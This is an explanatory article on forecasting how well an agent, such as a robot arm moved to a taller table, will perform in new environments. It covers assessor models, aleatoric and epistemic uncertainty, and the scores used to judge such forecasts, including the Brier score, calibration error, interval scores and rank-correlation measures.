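# How well learned predictors forecast an agent's performance in new environments

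## Predicting how an agent will perform where it has not been tried

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot arm, a self-driving car, or a language model that operates a computer. Developers test an agent under some conditions and then use it under others. In doing so, they forecast, often without saying so, that it will perform about as well under the new conditions. Researchers have tried to make this forecast explicit by training a separate model to predict the agent's performance. The model may output a probability of success, an expected score, or an interval around either. Its predictions are useful to the degree that they match the actual results, a property called calibration.

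### A robot and a taller table

A robot arm that picks objects off a table and drops them in a bin follows a *policy*, a rule that chooses each movement from what the robot's cameras show. The *environment* is the world the policy acts in. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the states the scene can be in, the observations the robot gets of those states, the actions it can take, and a transition function that gives the next state after each action. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*, or *rollout*. Designers attach a reward to each step, and the total over the episode is the *return*. The simplest scheme for picking gives a reward of 1 if the object ends up in the bin and 0 otherwise, so the average return over many episodes is the *success rate*.

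Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of episodes at a table 75 cm high, and its owner then moves it to one 85 cm high. This is a *shift*, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned or was tested and those in which it now operates. Gao and colleagues sort shifts by what they alter. A new tablecloth changes only the picture. A new surface height also changes the correct movement, because the gripper has to stop 10 cm sooner. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* that a robot's result on a new kitchen counter could be due to the counter's look or its height. They varied table height only in simulation, because varying it with the real robot was impractical.

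People are poor at judging by eye how much a change in the environment will lower an agent's performance. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), dimming the light from about 300 to 27 lux reduced one policy's successes from 49 to 46 in 50 trials. Rotating the camera by about 13° left it with 11 successes in 50, and its success rate ranged from 80% at sweeping a cylinder to zero at pressing a button. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, a 500-fold change in light intensity similarly had little effect on the policies tested, but they mostly needed the wrist camera to stay close to its usual position.

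Part of the explanation may be that a change in the environment does not always change what the policy receives as input. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four policies on a small robot arm and counted 20 successes in 40 trials in normal light and 19 in 40 in dim light. Although the room was more than eleven times darker, the front camera's images were only 3% darker, most likely because automatic exposure made up the difference. A predictor that used the light meter's reading as its input would have forecast a large drop in performance that did not occur.

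### Models that predict other models

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, object that AI evaluation mostly produces averages, and an average does not tell anyone how a particular system will behave in a particular new situation. They propose to treat the pile of past test results as training data for a separate model, which they call an *assessor* and write R̂(r | π, μ). Here π is a profile of the system, μ describes the situation, and r is the result. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, spell out what the assessor estimates:

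R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

where R(π, μ) is the score the system actually gets. If the score is only success or failure, the assessor outputs a probability of success. (In reinforcement learning π usually stands for the policy itself. In an assessor it can be any description of the system, even a crude one such as its size.)

An ordinary method such as logistic regression is enough to build an assessor. Each row of the training table holds the features of one situation, the features of one system and the score that system got there. For the robot arm, a row might list table height, object type, object position and policy version, followed by a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. To forecast the success rate at the 85 cm table, one enters the new height and averages the predicted probabilities over the object positions one expects to see. The title *Training on the Test Set* refers to training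 the assessor on test results, not the system being tested.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, call an assessor a *second-order* system because it predicts the scores of a first-order system, the *subject*. It needs neither the subject's output nor permission to run the subject. In their example, an assessor estimates how safely a self-driving car will complete a specific journey before it sets off, while a verifier checks the outcome afterwards. Because the assessor is separate from the subject, an outside auditor can build it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think every deployed AI system should come with one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes judging observed episodes from predicting outcomes through modelled rollouts, and warns that either can rank policies wrongly.

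The term *second-order model* also covers predictors that are very different from a table of test results, such as a simulator in which the policy runs, if they forecast another system's performance.

A fitted assessor may predict poorly in conditions its test results didn't include. Tešić and colleagues note that its coefficients depend on the distribution of tasks in the tests. If every row comes from tables between 70 and 80 cm high, the data don't constrain the model's predictions at 85 cm. A logistic regression will extend its slope past 80 cm, and a model made of decision trees will repeat the value it learned at the edge of the range, but the data support neither prediction. Tešić and colleagues favour a more structured model, a *measurement layout*, which infers an agent's capability and predicts a higher chance of success the further that capability exceeds the task's demands. This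 gives a reason to extrapolate, provided the person who specified the demands chose the right ones.

### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Much of the literature concerns a new policy in a known environment. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict the expected return of a policy that nobody has run. Because it is awkward to feed one neural network into another, they represent the policy by a fingerprint, which records what it would do in a small set of artificial "probing states". The predictor takes this fingerprint as input, and the probing states are adjusted during training to make the fingerprint more informative. The predictor outputs a probability for each of several equal-sized ranges of return.

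In Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and trained the predictor only on those with an average return of 30 or less, out of a maximum of 100. Each policy's responses to 20 probing states gave a fingerprint of 40 numbers. They then started from random policies and changed each one step by step to raise its predicted return. With small multi-layer policies, the search ended near the maximum from all five starting points, far above anything in the training data. This is decent evidence that the forecasts correctly indicate which changes improve a policy, which is all the search needs, but it doesn't test whether they are calibrated. The network also takes no description of the environment as input, so its forecast for a given policy would be the same if the pole were longer.

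Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, measured the probability that each of 100 language models assigns to the actions in 500 recorded runs of ALFWorld, a text-based household game. From these measurements and the success rates of the other 99 models, they predicted each model's success rate on 50 further ALFWorld tasks. The predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual success rates and a typical error of 9 percentage points. On MiniWoB++, a set of web-page tasks, the method predicted less accurately than model size alone. In every case, the other 99 models had already been tested in the same environment, so its difficulty was known.

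The taller table poses the reverse problem, in which the policy is known but the environment is new. The owner may have thousands of episodes from this arm and none from this table. Other policies may not have been tried there either. More data on the policy helps only to the extent that it helps predict how the policy will behave at the new height. This problem is harder, and a good score on unseen policies is weak evidence that a predictor can forecast performance in a new environment.

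*EarlyEval* (2026) describes predictors that estimate how an agent's run will end while it is still in progress, so that evaluators can stop early and save computation. One predictor estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure from the first part of the run, and the run continues when both are low. The method works for agents absent from its training data when it has been trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On the robot, a similar monitor could halt the arm as a grasp starts to slip. The monitor has the advantage of observing the new table, but it can make a forecast only after the robot has started work there.

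### Chance and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome itself involves chance (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the predictor lacks knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. The paper also quotes an example in which a weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from little data.

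Chance plays a large part in whether a robot succeeds on a given attempt. Because of an operator's mistake, Cowling ran one policy twice, ten minutes apart, on the same ten object placements. The policy succeeded on 7 of the 10 both times, but the two runs had the same outcome on only 6 placements. Two independent runs with a 70% success rate would match on 5.8 placements on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Ten pairs are too few to prove much, and placement did make some difference elsewhere in the same data. Still, a forecaster should not expect to predict all ten outcomes correctly. The proper forecast is a success rate of about 70%, and even that is uncertain, since 7 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

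When the arm is moved to a taller table, a predictor's epistemic uncertainty should grow, because its unfamiliarity with the table limits how sure it can be of the policy's success rate. Chance variation between episodes may rise or fall. If the success rate drops from 95% to 50%, individual outcomes become less predictable, but if it drops to zero, they become perfectly predictable. That change comes from the table and the arm, regardless of what the predictor has seen. A predictor that reports 90% with the same narrow interval at both heights fails to account for its added uncertainty about the rate at the new height.

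Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, looked for the effect in networks that estimate depth from a photograph. When they moved a network from the dataset it had learned on to unfamiliar indoor scenes, its epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while its aleatoric variance fell only slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. In networks that label the parts of an image, the epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but the aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The principle is sound, but a network's estimate of chance is itself a prediction and can be wrong on unfamiliar images.

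More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, although the textbook definition suggests that it does. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small construction. Results in the old condition are coin flips unaffected by some hidden fact, while the result in the new condition depends entirely on that fact. A single episode in the new condition therefore reveals the fact, whereas a million more in the old condition would provide no information about it. Real tables 10 cm apart have more in common than these two conditions, so the construction is a limiting case. The limit is approached smoothly, with the amount of data needed growing in inverse proportion to the share that comes from the new condition.

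Young also criticizes a popular way to measure ignorance, which is to train several networks from different random starting points and see how much they disagree. The networks can agree because they are all ignorant of the same thing. In an experiment with eight small networks, the true ignorance stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information) throughout training, while the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because all eight converged on the same hedged answer.

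The line between chance and ignorance also depends on what information the predictor has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is no longer pure luck if the coin's exact physical state is known. Likewise, an assessor with no information on where the object lies has to treat the effect of placement as chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) observes that researchers do not all use the two words in the same way. Ignorance here means the predictor's lack of information about the outcome, not the robot's lack of skill. If a policy has not learned how to grasp at 85 cm, its assessor may still predict with certainty that it will fail.

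### What a predictor can draw on

Predictors of an agent's performance can use five kinds of evidence. Logs of what an agent saw and did can be used to estimate what a different policy would have earned in the same environment. The distance between new observations and familiar ones can warn of failure without trial outcomes from the new environment, but the two may be only loosely related, as with dim light or a turned camera. The policy can also be run in a physics simulator or a generated video, in which case the forecast is only as accurate as the simulation. A predictor can take features of the task, such as table height, as direct input; for language models, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses ratings of 18 kinds of demand that a question makes. Finally, some agents can be asked how confident they are.

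### What a wrong forecast costs

If a forecast is too high, people may deploy an agent that fails. Kendall and Gal open their paper with the first death involving an assisted-driving system, in May 2016, when the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have avoided the crash if it had assigned high uncertainty to that reading. If a forecast is too low, people may leave a working agent unused. This error is harder to detect than a high forecast, which is soon exposed by the deployed agent's failures, because an unused agent produces no results to compare with the forecast.

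Suppose each success is worth 1, each failure loses 9, and leaving the arm switched off is worth 0. Using the arm is worthwhile only if its success rate exceeds 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. If the forecast is 95% but the true rate is 80%, the owner switches the arm on and loses an average of 1 per episode. If those figures are reversed, the owner leaves it off and forgoes an average gain of 0.5 per episode. The same 15-point error therefore loses the owner twice as much when the forecast is too high, though the imbalance can reverse where failures are less harmful. An error that does not cross the threshold, such as a forecast of 99% when the true rate is 93%, does not change the decision.

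The owner can usually try the arm at the new table a few times before deciding. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who must decide immediately, but not to someone who can refuse, delay or gather information. If the owner already knows that the success rate at 85 cm is close to 70%, twenty trials there will only confirm that the arm should stay off. If 70% is a guess extrapolated from data on lower tables, the same trials may be very useful because they could change the decision.

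## How a forecast of performance is scored

Most methods for scoring a probability forecast come from meteorology, where forecasters publish probabilities every day and soon learn what happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the usual scoring systems led forecasters to focus on the score instead of the weather. Forecasters could sometimes get a better score by announcing something other than what they expected, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". The same problem is worse for people who train assessors, because a training algorithm selects for whatever forecasts score best.

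### Why the Brier score favours honest forecasts

Brier proposed to average the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are always certain and always wrong score 1. Brier added the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so scores in his 1950 paper run from 0 to 2. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives both versions, and it is worth checking which one each paper uses before comparing their scores.

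Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is q but states p. The score that this forecaster should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state one's true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the penalty is infinite if an event forecast with zero probability occurs.

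Averaging the plain difference |p − y| is improper, because forecasters can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe. Someone who believes the chance of success is 70% expects an average difference of 0.42 if they state 0.7, but only 0.30 if they state 1. On the Brier score, stating 0.7 gives the better expected result, 0.21 against 0.30.

Gneiting and Raftery show how much the choice of scoring rule can matter with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model. The runs agreed too closely, with a typical error of 3.30 millibars but a spread of only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors and checked which factor scored best under each rule. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, which would correctly widen the forecasts. Under two improper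 rules, the best factors were 0.05 and 0.02, which would shrink the spread of already overconfident forecasts almost to nothing.

### Two predictors and a hundred environments

Suppose an agent makes one attempt in each of 100 new environments. Predictor A gives it a 0.9 chance of success in 50 of them, and the agent succeeds in 35 of those. In the other 50, A gives it a 0.3 chance, and the agent succeeds in 15. Predictor B gives it a 0.5 chance in all 100.

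| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Reliability term (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Resolution term (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Three of these rows come from a decomposition that Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

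Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate it, one groups the cases by the probability stated. Let nₖ be the number of cases with forecast pₖ, oₖ the share of them that succeeded, and ō the success rate over all N cases. Then

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. For A it is half of (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.02, because the forecasts of 0.3 exactly matched that group's success rate. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate. A's groups succeeded 70% and 30% of the time, each 0.2 away from the overall 50%, which gives 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is the same for every predictor tested on them.

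The last row is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The 50 successes and 50 failures form 2,500 pairs. A gave the success the higher forecast in 1,225 pairs and gave both cases the same forecast in 1,050, so its AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. It would still be 0.70 if A had stated 0.31 and 0.30 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, so the AUROC does not measure calibration.

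B is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an owner choose where to use the agent. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1, an owner who follows A will use the agent in the 50 environments with high forecasts and earn 35 − 15 = 20. An owner who follows B has no reason to prefer one environment to another, and using the agent in all of them earns nothing. Dawid (1982) makes the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but Dawid doesn't think this alone makes the forecasts good.

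A's miscalibration can still lead to a bad decision. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 4, the agent is worth using only where its success rate exceeds 80%. An owner who trusts A's forecasts of 0.9 uses the agent and loses 25 (35 − 15 × 4), while an owner who trusts B leaves it off and loses nothing. People can compare a calibrated forecast directly with their own threshold, even if a better-informed forecast exists, and *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives this as a main reason to want calibration.

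Miscalibration is much easier to repair than poor resolution. Replacing A's 0.9 with the observed 0.7 lowers its Brier score to 0.21. Siegert proves in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the gain from this kind of correction always equals the reliability term. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts with the same fault as A's. Rain followed 7% of the forecasts below 20% and only half of those of 80% or more, so rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the highest forecasts were too high. No such correction can help B, because it gives every environment the same number. Statistical correction can enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution, according to Zhu and Ebert's notes on forecast verification.

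The corrected score of 0.21 uses the same outcomes to make the correction and to test it, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such estimates overstate what recalibration can achieve. The bias is small with 50 outcomes for each forecast value and large with three or four. A correction learned from old environments also may not hold in new ones, since A's 0.9 might need to become 0.7 at one table and 0.4 at the next.

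### Skill compared with what?

A Brier score of 0.23 means little on its own, because forecasts score better where outcomes are easier to predict. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.95 scores 0.0475. Meteorologists therefore report a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of a reference forecast)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference forecast, and a negative value is worse than the reference. The usual reference states the overall success rate, called the base rate, for every case. A's skill is then 1 − 0.23/0.25 = 0.08, and B's is zero. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while stating 30% every time scored 0.42, so the forecasts had a skill of 0.55. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a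 proper score, though for the Brier version the benefit from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.

The choice of reference matters more when conditions have shifted, because nobody knows the base rate of the new environments before testing there. If the agent had succeeded in 80% of its attempts in familiar environments, someone without an assessor would probably forecast 0.8 everywhere, which would score 0.34 on the 100 new ones. Against that reference, A has a skill of 0.32 and B has 0.26. B cannot tell one new environment from another, but it now has some skill because it correctly anticipates the average drop in success. Brier thought that a forecaster deserved credit for this, and a developer deciding whether to enter a new market with the agent would probably agree. A test of a predictor should ideally report its skill against both the base rate in the new environments and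 the success rate in familiar ones.

Siegert recommends comparing a forecast with the best alternative that people could easily use instead. In Siegert's example, a forecasting system for European summer temperatures reduced the error score by about 36% relative to the historical distribution, but by about 23% relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Much of the system's apparent skill came from a warming trend that anyone could have used.

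### Measuring calibration on its own

The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between forecast and observed frequency:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ|

The expected calibration error for predictor A is half of 0.2, or 0.10. This measure resembles the reliability term without the squaring, and it is the most common measure of calibration in machine learning. It has several defects besides giving predictor B a perfect score.

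A model rarely outputs the same number twice, so researchers sort its forecasts into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the success rate there. Errors within a bin can cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin where half the forecasts are 0.35, half are 0.65, and the true rate is 0.5 for all of them. The ECE is zero although every forecast is off by 0.15. Narrower bins reduce this cancelling but contain fewer outcomes. With one forecast per bin, the success rate is always 0 or 1, and Murphy's reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

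Small samples also make calibrated predictors look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated predictor makes forecasts of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten outcomes for each, its ECE will average about 0.10 by chance alone, the same as predictor A's. Yet the evidence against A is strong, because a true success rate of 90% would produce 35 or fewer successes in 50 less than once in a thousand tests. Readers can't distinguish these cases by ECE without knowing the number of outcomes in each bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to the number of bins. It adds that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the version of ECE that squares the gaps can be guaranteed to approach the true value.

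Without bins, a negligible change in the forecasts can make the ECE jump, as Gopalan and Hu explain. Suppose a predictor predicts 0.5 for every case and half succeed, so its ECE is zero. If it now predicts 0.50001 for the cases that succeed and 0.49999 for those that fail, the first group has a success rate of 1 and the second a rate of 0, so the ECE rises to about 0.5. Yet the forecasts have become slightly more informative, and the Brier score has improved slightly.

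For these reasons, an ECE is best read alongside a Brier score and a *calibration curve*, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. The curve at least shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low, and over what range.

### Errors that cancel between environments

An average over environments can hide errors in each of them. Suppose a predictor gives an agent a 0.7 chance of success in each of two environments, and the agent makes the same number of attempts in both. The true success rates are 0.9 and 0.5. The agent succeeds 70% of the time in the pooled results, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero apart from sampling noise, even though the forecast is off by 0.2 in each environment.

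The error does raise the Brier score, which averages 0.21, whereas the correct forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 would average 0.17. But Murphy's decomposition of the pooled data attributes the whole difference to a lack of resolution and gives a reliability term of 0, which means perfect reliability. The reliability term is 0.04 when calculated separately in each environment.

Gopalan and Hu describe a medical version of the problem, in which a model predicts disease risk accurately for the general population but not for a small group with a certain medical history. A stronger requirement, *multicalibration*, is that forecasts match observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups. Dawid describes a similar but even more demanding requirement, that the average forecast in any set of cases should approach the observed frequency as the set grows, as long as the decision to include a case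 doesn't depend on its outcome. For an agent, the sets could be all attempts at one table height, or all attempts in dim light with an unfamiliar object. In practice, each added condition leaves fewer attempts to check.

Pooling can also inflate an AUROC. If mugs are harder to grasp than blocks at every table, a predictor that uses only the type of object will separate successes from failures fairly well in data from many tables, even if it cannot forecast the effect of a taller table. When language-model agents restate their confidence during a run, pooling across stages can hide errors at particular stages. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found overconfidence late in runs that disappeared when results were averaged over all stages.

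### Intervals and distributions for a return

Many agents earn a return that can take a range of values, such as points in a game or metres walked before falling. A predictor may forecast this return as an interval, for example "between 60 and 80, with 90% probability". The basic check is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the actual result. Intervals given with 90% probability should contain it 90% of the time.

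Coverage is easy to achieve with intervals so wide that nobody can use them, so researchers usually report the average width beside it. The *interval score* combines the two. For an interval from l to u, stated with probability 1 − α, and a result x, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − x) if x is below l

(u − l) + (2/α)(x − u) if x is above u

and just the width, u − l, if the interval contains x. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and each unit of a miss costs 20. An interval from 60 to 80 has a penalty of 20 if the return is 70 and 120 if it is 55. A more cautious interval from 50 to 90 has a penalty of 40 in both cases. Gneiting and Raftery show that this score is proper, so a forecaster does best by stating the interval he or she believes in.

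They also show why coverage and average width are insufficient even together. They simulated a series whose next value was sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three methods for 95% intervals. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 wide on average, had a penalty of 10.64, while a method with an average width of 4.00 had a lower penalty of 9.55. The first method's intervals shrank to a single point when the next value was hardest to predict, and were slightly wider elsewhere to make up for the misses. The third method used one fixed interval for all cases, which gave a width of 5.45 and a penalty of 16.09.

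A predictor of agents' returns could unintentionally have the right coverage overall but the wrong coverage in both familiar and new environments. If 80% of the test cases come from familiar environments, where its 90% intervals contain 98% of the results, and 20% come from new ones, where they contain 58%, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The intervals are too wide for familiar environments and far too narrow for new ones, where the forecast matters.

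Some predictors output a whole probability distribution. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, covers this case. Let F(y) be the stated probability that the return is at most y, and let 1{y ≥ x} be 1 when y is at or above the actual return x and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the return be at most y?". Suppose a predictor gives equal chances to returns of 50 and 70, and the actual return is 70. For every y between those values, the predicted probability F(y) is 0.5 and the correct answer is 0, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 20 = 5. A forecast of exactly 60 would have a CRPS of 10, because the CRPS of a single-value forecast is its absolute error. The CRPS is in the same unit as the return, which makes it convenient for comparing a predictor that states its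 uncertainty with one that doesn't.

### Predictors that may decline to answer

A predictor can also attach a confidence to its answer and abstain when the confidence is low. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) evaluates such predictors on questions about which of two policies will earn more from given starting states. It sets a confidence threshold and calculates the share of questions with confidence at or above it, called "coverage", and the average error on those questions, called the *selective risk*. This coverage is unrelated to the coverage of intervals. Lowering the threshold traces out a *risk-coverage curve*. A good predictor has a low error rate when it answers only the questions with the highest confidence, and the error rises as it answers more.

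The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. If confidence is random, the expected area equals the error rate on all questions. Koul and colleagues also use the *reverse-pair proportion*, the share of question pairs in which the predictor is more confident about the question with the larger error. They tested several ways to derive confidence from a group of learned simulators that may disagree, and most variations brought no sizeable, consistent improvement.

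This kind of test measures whether a predictor's confidence indicates which of its answers are wrong, which neither calibration nor AUROC measures. Suppose predictor A from the earlier example forecasts "success" where it states 0.9 and "failure" where it states 0.3. It is more confident in its forecasts of success (0.9, against 0.7 for failure), but it is right in 35 of 50 cases in both groups. Its error rate is therefore 30% whether it answers for all 100 environments or only for the 50 where it is more confident. A can still help an owner choose environments, even though its confidence does not help identify its wrong answers.

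When a test mixes familiar and new environments, a predictor that can abstain may achieve a very low selective risk by answering only in the familiar ones, leaving people without forecasts where they need them. Evaluations should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside the risk, with separate figures for the new environments.

### Correlations and rankings

Studies of robot simulators usually skip all of these scores and report how well predicted success rates correlate with real ones. The *Pearson correlation*, r, measures how closely the points fit a straight line, from −1 to 1. The *Spearman correlation*, ρ, applies to ranks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, uses both. If dᵢ is the difference between an item's predicted and real rank among N items without ties, then

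ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, criticize both measures. Pearson's r penalizes a simulator that ranks policies correctly but along a curve, and it can change drastically because of noise when the policies are about equally good. Spearman's ρ ignores how much a mistake in the ranking matters. They propose the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV. For two policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the violation is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order and 0 if it doesn't. Then

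MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these over all policies, so 0 is best. If a simulator swaps two neighbours among four policies, Spearman's ρ falls to 0.8 whether their real success rates differ by 1 point or by 40. The MMRV is 0.005 for a 1-point difference and 0.20 for a 40-point difference.

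The measures can disagree. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five robot policies in three simulators and on a real robot, under several kinds of change. In SIMPLER, the simulator built by Li and colleagues, ρ was much better for visual changes than for changed object layouts (0.70 against 0.30), but MMRV was worse (0.102 against 0.056). SIMPLER misranked more pairs of policies on layouts, though the policies in those pairs differed less in real performance. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because a random order of five policies reaches a ρ of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

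None of the three measures detects forecasts that are all too high or too low by the same amount, which is a serious problem for anyone who needs the success rate itself. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75, and a predictor gives 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. Every forecast is 20 percentage points too high, but the forecasts rise linearly with the real rates and rank the policies correctly, so r = 1, ρ = 1 and the MMRV is 0. The robot's owner from the earlier example, who gains 1 from a success and loses 9 from a failure, needs a success rate above 90% to profit. If the owner trusted the forecast of 0.95, they would switch on a policy that succeeds 75% of the time and lose 1.5 per episode on average.

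Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They want a simulator that developers can use to find which of two policies is better, not one that reproduces real success rates. A constant error is harmless for that purpose. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports such an error in a video model that imitates a robot's surroundings. The predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. A simple way to detect this is the *mean bias error*, the average of predicted minus real success rates, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports for a simulator of surgical robots. In the example above it is 0.20. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so the average absolute error should be reported with it.

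### How much error is only noise

All these comparisons score the forecast against a success rate estimated from a limited number of trials. If an agent's true rate is 0.5 and testers run 20 trials, the measured rate will differ from 0.5 by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect forecast will seem to be off by about 9 points. This error is smaller when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

| Trials | Average apparent error of a perfect forecast, true rate 0.5 | The same, true rate 0.9 |
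|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 2 points |

These are averages, and a single measurement can be much further off. *RoboLab* puts the 95% interval after 10 trials at about ±30 points for success rates near 0.5 and ±19 near 0.9, and recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 trials per policy with conventional error limits. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, cites a case with 20 trials per policy in which the policy that scored 18 points lower still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one. By the calculation in *Physical AI*, even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low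 as 83.2%, below the 90% that the robot's owner needs.

Testers can subtract the noise from a predictor's error if they work with squares. For a forecast p, a true rate q and n independent trials, the expected squared difference between the forecast and the measured rate is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n

Suppose a predictor forecasts an agent's success rate in many environments, each with 20 trials and a true rate near 0.5. Its mean squared error against the observed rates is 0.0225, a typical error of 15 percentage points. Sampling noise accounts for 0.25/20 = 0.0125 of the mean squared error, and the remaining 0.01 is the predictor's own, a typical error of 10 percentage points. If the remainder after subtracting noise is close to zero or negative, the test had too few trials to reveal any error of the predictor.

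The subtraction assumes the trials are independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a long continuous session, in which case the noise is larger than the formula implies. For claims about unseen objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts each object once, however many times the robot tried it.

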